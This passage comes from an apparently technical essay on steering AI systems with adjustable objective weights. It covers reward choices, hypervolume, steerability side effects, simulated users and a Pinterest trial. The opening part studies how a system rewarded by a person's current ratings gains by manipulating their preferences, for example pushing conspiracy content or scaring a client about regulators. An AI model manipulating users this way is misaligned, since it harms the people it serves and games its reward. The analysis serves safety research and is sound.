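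and each version of the person has a separate reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). Including the client's current weights in the state lets one reward describe changing priorities, but it doesn't settle which version of the client should judge each step.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If the system's reward is Bob's rating at the time, showing him one at each step gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so the total becomes positive at the third step. No policy is best for both the original Bob, who would want this never to happen, and the converted Bob, who would want it always to happen. Carroll and colleagues add that a different story with the same mathematics can make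 the influence look welcome, so the equations alone can't be used to identify the legitimate version of a person.

The same incentive exists in the example project. The best plan is worth 0.69 to a client with the early weights, 0.80 to one with the late weights, and 0.9 to one who cares only about speed. In Masters and colleagues' formal model, the manager's reward depends on the client's current weights. If the manager could influence those weights, it would gain 0.11 per step by frightening an early client about regulators, and even more by making the client care only about speed. If the persuasion took five steps in which no work got done, the manager would recover the loss after another 32 steps.

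Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for problems with two possible views and a one-way change between them. If influence raises the long-run average reward by some fixed margin, a system that plans far enough ahead will choose it. Planning only one step ahead isn't safe either, because a recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though users later lose trust in it.

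They then compare eight candidate objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person as they are at that step | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | the person as they are at the end | ignores earlier objections, so even quick manipulation pays |
| Initial reward | the person as they were at the start | locks in old views, and may make the later person miserable |
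| Natural shifts | the person as they would have become without the system | gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | the current person, with influence forbidden | may leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | the current person, one step ahead | less capable, and still open to clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one version chosen as correct | somebody has to choose it |
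| ParetoUD | every version, none of which may prefer inaction | inaction may be the only option left |

Using the initial reward as a safeguard would keep the manager on plan A for all 100 steps, and it would not stop a system from influencing the person it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system serving his initial wish pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is too cautious for the example project. If the work would follow plan B without the manager, any use of A or C leaves the early, middle or late client worse off, so the manager can never depart from B.

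Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective will be right everywhere. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

A policy that only reads the weights can avoid the incentive to influence them. In the usual training loop, a random draw sets the weights and the policy can't change them, so training never rewards it for doing so. Its parameters stay fixed after deployment, so it can't learn then that persuasion would increase its reward. The manager also can't influence the simulator's scheduled changes at steps 35 and 70.

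The incentive returns if developers train the manager with clients who react to it and score each step by the weights those clients hold at that step. It returns more slowly if an operator keeps whichever version of the manager gets the best satisfaction ratings. A reward model can also introduce it, since annotators judge an answer after reading it and may reward flattery. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare ordinary RLHF to the final reward. Giving a policy its weights as numbers doesn't remove habits it learned from such a reward model.

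Some influence is harmless or useful. A client who learns of a new regulation should probably change the weights. The operator can reward the manager for accurate reports rather than for satisfied clients, and can log what the manager told the client before each change. For a large change, the person who approves it should have a source of information other than the manager.

### Whether control belongs at inference time

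*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that steering of this kind should be a central goal of alignment research. People's values conflict, so no single trade-off suits everyone. Because retraining a large model for every combination of preferences is infeasible, control must move from training to deployment. The paper proposes combining two fields that learn from recorded data, one on trade-offs between objectives and one on safety limits. Training would produce reusable representations of the trade-offs and the limits, and users would then steer within those limits.

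Much of this is convincing, and separating adjustable objectives from fixed limits makes steering tolerable when harmlessness is at stake. The premise about retraining is weaker than it looks, because a few stored policies can cover many combinations, as they do in the example.

A harder problem is that steering serves people one at a time. The four stakeholders share one report, so they still need a rule for combining their weights, and the choice between B and C depends on that rule. Inference-time control would nearly solve the problem if each of them wanted a separate report. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may reinforce people's existing views and narrow what they see, and they cite calls to limit it.

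Moving control of the weights to deployment also moves responsibility for choosing them. A developer can test a fixed trade-off before release, but a user who can adjust the weights may choose a setting that nobody has tested. Restricting the weights to permitted ranges reduces this risk, but it also reduces the flexibility advocated in the position paper.

People disagree about which values are negotiable. A sales lead may be willing to trade some compliance for speed, while a compliance officer may see most compliance requirements as fixed limits. If training builds the limits into the model, someone has to settle that dispute before any user changes the weights.

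## Testing whether the policy adapts

An operator who lets clients change the weights has to test the policy across the whole range of settings, and also test how it responds when the weights change. A policy can do well under any fixed weights and still respond badly to a change halfway through a project.

It helps to make the test harder in stages. The tester first runs the policy under many fixed weight vectors. Next, the tester changes the weights during a task and gives the policy the new values. Then the tester hides the new values, so the policy has to infer them from choices and returned drafts. Finally, the tester repeats the test with users and scorers that played no part in training.

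Testing in this order helps locate the cause of a failure. Suppose a manager in the example project totals 72.5 points when given the current weights and 68 when it has to infer them. Perfect adaptation would total 73.7, so the manager loses 1.2 points by following the weights imperfectly and 4.5 by detecting changes late or misreading them. A tester who ran only the hidden version would see a loss of 5.7 and might retrain a policy that already follows known weights well. Some clients in the hidden version should never change their minds. Otherwise, a manager that reacts to every complaint will look better than it is.

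### What hypervolume misses

Hypervolume is the most common score for a sweep. On speed and compliance alone, plan A scores (0.9, 0.3), B (0.6, 0.5) and C (0.2, 0.9). With a reference point of zero, each plan covers the rectangle of outcomes that are no better than it on either objective. C covers 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. B adds a strip 0.4 wide and 0.5 high, or 0.20, and A adds one 0.3 wide and 0.3 high, or 0.09. The hypervolume of the three plans is therefore 0.47, compared with 0.39 for A and C alone.

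Hypervolume depends on which outcomes a policy produces, but not on which requests produced them. A policy that returns C when the client asks for speed and A when the client asks for compliance has the same hypervolume as one that follows the requests. But the client gets 0.45 instead of 0.69 under the early weights, and 0.39 instead of 0.80 under the late weights. The table compares three policies under the early, middle and late weights.

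| Plans chosen | Hypervolume | Average total at the requested weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (obeys) | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0 |
| C, B, A (reversed) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Always B | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.185 |

Always choosing B covers the least but serves clients much better than the reversed policy.

Whether expected utility solves this problem depends on which of two definitions is used. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, averages the totals that the policy earns under the weights it receives. An older definition scores each weight vector by the best result anywhere in the policy's set. Under that definition the reversed policy also gets 0.74, because its set contains all three plans.

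*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem in three video games. The study compared a weight-conditioned agent with an ordinary one that ignores the weights, using the best of 30 training runs for each. It also measured the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its score. A correlation of 1 means a higher weight always brings a higher score, and −1 means it always brings a lower one. Expected utility here follows the older definition.

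| Game | Hypervolume, ignores weights | Hypervolume, conditioned | Expected utility, ignores weights | Expected utility, conditioned | Rank correlations, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team battle | **1.33** | 0.37 | **2.31** | 1.69 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | **1.17** | 1.02 | **1.99** | 1.97 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | **0.43** | 5.68 | **5.82** | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

The agent that ignored the weights had the higher hypervolume in two of the three games. De las Heras Molins and colleagues rightly conclude that the usual measures can't detect whether an agent obeys. But the table's figure of 1.69 for the conditioned agent in the team battle is the most it could have averaged, because the older definition assumes that an agent always picks its best result for each client. The other agent averaged about 2.31, so clients would on average have done better with the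 agent that ignored their weights.

Hypervolume also depends on the reference point, which these researchers placed slightly beyond the worst scores. With the example's reference point of zero, A and C together cover 0.39 and B alone covers 0.30. Moving the reference point to (0.1, 0.2) would reverse the ranking, with B covering 0.15 and A and C together covering 0.14.

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated city-planning problems, uses a similar rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 should mean no relationship. On each of its three largest problems, the network with the highest hypervolume followed the weights least well. In one case, that network had more than four times the hypervolume of a simpler one, but its rank correlation score was 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the simpler network.

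The sweep can also reveal bad results even when the true Pareto front is unknown. In the same three problems, only 11–20% of each network's results were not dominated by another result from the same sweep. For the rest, the client would have done at least as well with a different request.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the response. If speed rises only from 0.500 to 0.501 as its weight goes from 0 to 1, the correlation can still be perfect. It is also calculated for one objective at a time, while the best plan depends on all the weights. The early and late clients both give quality a weight of 0.3, but their best plans score 0.4 and 0.8 on it. Even the obedient policy therefore gets a correlation of only 0.87 for quality, the same as the reversed policy. *Bone Soups* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the share of pairs of weight vectors for which the results are in the right order on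 every objective.

### Measures of adaptation

These measures cover most of what a client would notice.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Return at the requested weights | average the weighted totals, using the weights the policy received |
| Worst-served preference | find the weight vector with the largest regret |
| Regret after a shift | add up the regret at each step after the change |
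| Steps to recover | count the steps until the total stays close to the best for the new weights |
| Side effects | measure changes in qualities that the client did not ask to change |

Regret and recovery time can rank two managers differently. Suppose one manager keeps using A for four steps after step 35 and then switches to B, losing 1.0 point in total. Another switches to C immediately and stays there until step 70, losing 0.03 points per step, or 1.05 in total. If recovery means scoring within 5% of B, the second manager recovers at once, because C's 0.70 is about 4% below B's 0.73. If it means within 2%, that manager never recovers. The tester should choose the margin before the test and report both measures.

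The tester should also compare the policy's result with the best result still possible when the priorities change. If rushed work in the first 35 steps has damaged the project, even a manager that reacts instantly can't undo all the damage, and the tester might mistake it for slow adaptation.

There is less evidence about changes during a task than about sweeps. De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights halfway through one 1,000-step game of Tetris, from favoring quick drops and combinations to favoring rotation. The agent rotated pieces more after a short lag, which they attribute to the network's memory of earlier steps. They give no figure for regret or recovery time. Manager Agent Gym schedules such changes but reports averages over whole runs. *ACCORD* tests preferences that emerge during a task.

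### Steerability and side effects

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects by asking language models to rewrite texts. Fixed formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request specified changes to three of these scores, in words such as "much more formal" or "slightly shorter", and left the fourth alone. The main test had 64 texts with 32 requests each.

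The steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested scores and the actual ones. Chang and colleagues split it into miscalibration, which is moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction, and side effects, which are movement in other directions. Suppose a text scores 0.3 on both difficulty and formality, and the client wants difficulty raised to 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality rose by 0.3 and the total movement was 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

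That was close to the typical result. Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718 and a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing scores at random. Larger models were more accurate in the size of their changes but had nearly as many side effects. The error was 0.404 when a request moved reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, such as making a text both harder to read and more formal, and rose to 0.535 for the less usual requests that moved them in opposite directions.

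More detailed prompts did little to reduce side effects. Picking the best of four rewrites by an 8B model gave an error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 on a single attempt, but the researchers used the same formulas to pick the best rewrite and to grade it.

Chang and colleagues also trained the 8B model to reduce its error on difficulty and formality alone. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but its side-effect score worsened slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The starting score was misleadingly good because the untrained model copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. Training nearly removed the gap in side effects between usual and unusual combinations, which they count as progress. The gap closed mostly because the score for usual combinations worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for unusual ones only improved from 0.330 to 0.317.

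Newer models may do better, but later work still finds similar problems. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control weakens as requests become more specific, although it tested only one quality at a time, on single prompts. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models on 67 behaviours by changing their activations. Side effects were common and often one-way, so steering behaviour X changed behaviour Y but not the reverse. They were largely predictable before any steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes running each steered model and the original on the same prompts and comparing their language quality, general ability and safety.

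Anyone testing the weights has to allow for unavoidable changes. Moving from B to C lowers speed by 0.4, but none of the available plans increases compliance without losing speed. If the reports also became twice as long for no reason, that would be a side effect.

### What to compare the policy with

A policy's total needs to be compared with the totals for a fixed policy and for perfect adaptation. In the example project, always choosing B earns 67.3 points and perfect adaptation earns 73.7, so a policy that earns 71 has closed 58% of the gap. The fixed policy must be a good compromise, because almost any policy would seem to adapt well compared with a manager that always chose A and earned 52.7.

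The next baseline is plain prompting, in which the tester writes the same weights into the prompt of a model without special training. If that model scores 70 points and the trained policy scores 71, the training has added only one point. When Lee and colleagues tried this, their 2023 model hardly responded to the weights. A tester today should use the best model the client could otherwise rent.

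Comparing the shared network with policies trained separately for each weight vector shows how much performance the shared network gives up. The separate policies don't set a strict upper limit on performance, because separate training can also fall short of the best possible policy, as it evidently did in the tests where MAESTRO beat them. The tester may only have the resources to train separate policies for a few weight vectors, which should include extreme ones.

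Another easy check is to give the policy random weights but score it with the client's weights. If the total score hardly falls, the policy was not using the weights it was given.

### When the scorer is wrong

The tester should rescore the policy's answers with reward models not used in training, as Lee and colleagues did. But two reward models trained on similar comparisons may have the same faults, so their agreement is weak reassurance.

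Language models used as judges make errors too. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and rate the agent that served them. GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, but was slightly harsher than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

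A judge that overrates every plan by the same amount would still rank them correctly. Uneven errors are more harmful because they can change the ranking. Under the middle weights, B beats C by 0.03, so a judge that overrates only C's quality by 0.06 would put C ahead and mark a manager that followed the weights as wrong.

Automatic checks also disagreed with people. People considered the conversation successful in 70.6% of the cases that the benchmark's program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the cases it passed. Some of this disagreement may be the customers' mistake, since a customer can be happy with a refund that company policy forbids. But the client's judgement should carry more weight than the program's when the test concerns the client's own priorities.

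### Simulated users and real ones

In tests with hidden weights, a language model usually plays the client. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, checked this practice on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change or return orders. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of agent success with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%, and asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers instead.

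The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans and, by design, an average of 50% of the time with simulated customers on the same tasks. At each level of difficulty, the two rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. Chance probably explains part of this gap, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where the agent succeeded with 39.0% of people.

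The simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 points, than for speakers of Standard American English, with an average error of 11.7. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

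In the study with 451 people, a newer agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to be more polite, give more information at once and complain less. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. This matters a great deal for hidden weights, because a simulated client may explain exactly what has changed and leave the manager nothing to infer, when a real client might have written only "too rushed". *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes more generally that a simulated user who leaks information, invents facts or stops early changes the task, even if the scoring stays the same.

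Checking the simulator is itself difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work, forgetting constraints or favouring one agent. They adapted four existing sets of quality checks. Two caught six of the faults, one caught five, and the set from the study with 451 people caught none. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, though they had designed them with such failures in mind. They then compared six simulators on ranking agents, matching users' overall habits and staying true to individual users, and none was best at all three.

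A sensible compromise is to compare many policies with simulators, then repeat a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. However, the people in both τ-bench studies were acting out instructions. A proper test of changing priorities needs some clients who are doing their own work and change their minds for their own reasons.

### A live test at Pinterest

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested adjustable trade-offs on real users of Pinterest, where people save images called Pins. For each visit to the home feed, a ranking model scores about 2,000 Pins on several predicted outcomes and ranks them by a weighted sum. Engineers had set the weights by hand, using the same values for everyone. For each request, the new system sets two of the weights by choosing from 49 combinations of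 values.

It uses two value functions. One estimates the chance that a request s with ranking weights a will lead the user to save a Pin, and the other the chance that the user will view a related Pin. The system picks the ranking weights that maximise

α Q_related(s, a) + (1 − α) Q_save(s, a),

where α runs from 0 to 1. Engineers train the value functions once. Afterwards, managers can shift the balance between saves and related views by changing α in a settings file, without retraining anything.

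To collect training data, the company used random ranking weights for up to 1.25% of requests. The researchers used the same kind of data to estimate the effect of any α before a live test. They took the requests where the random choice matched what the system would have chosen, about one in 49, and averaged the outcomes. After testing 25 values of α this way, they tried three in a two-week live test, each on 1% of traffic. The table shows changes from the existing system.

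| α | Saves, estimated | Saves, live | Related views, estimated | Related views, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

Raising α moved both outcomes in the expected direction. The share of visits with at least one important positive action changed by −0.09%, −0.02% and +0.13% at the three α settings.

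The researchers report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between the estimated and live results, but each is based on only three points, and a correlation can be high even when the estimates are much too large or too small. The estimate for related views at α = 0.24 was about four times too high, and at 0.21 it had the wrong sign. In another test, α varied with how active users were. For the least active group, one setting was estimated to raise saves by 3.12% but lowered them by 1.42% in the live test. The estimates are therefore useful for choosing which settings to try, but they can't replace the live test.

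The second test also shows roughly how noisy the results are. All three versions used the same α for the most frequent savers, yet the change in their saves ranged from −0.11% to +0.36%.

The researchers also tested fixed ranking weights, setting the two weights for everyone to the averages that the new system had chosen. Saves fell by 0.24% with the fixed weights but rose by 0.12% with the new system. Related views rose by 0.07% with the fixed weights and 0.21% with the new system. The differences are small, but they suggest that the benefit came from adjusting the weights to each request, not from better averages.

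Pinterest's system is good evidence that changing a single number, α, can move one trained system along a real trade-off. It amounts to a short sweep of α with real users and real outcomes. It does not test whether a system can work out the right α, because people set it to suit the company's priorities. It also covers only two objectives. The system accounts for only the immediate results of each request, so a new α can take full effect at the next one, whereas a manager at step 35 still has to deal with the work it did under the old weights.
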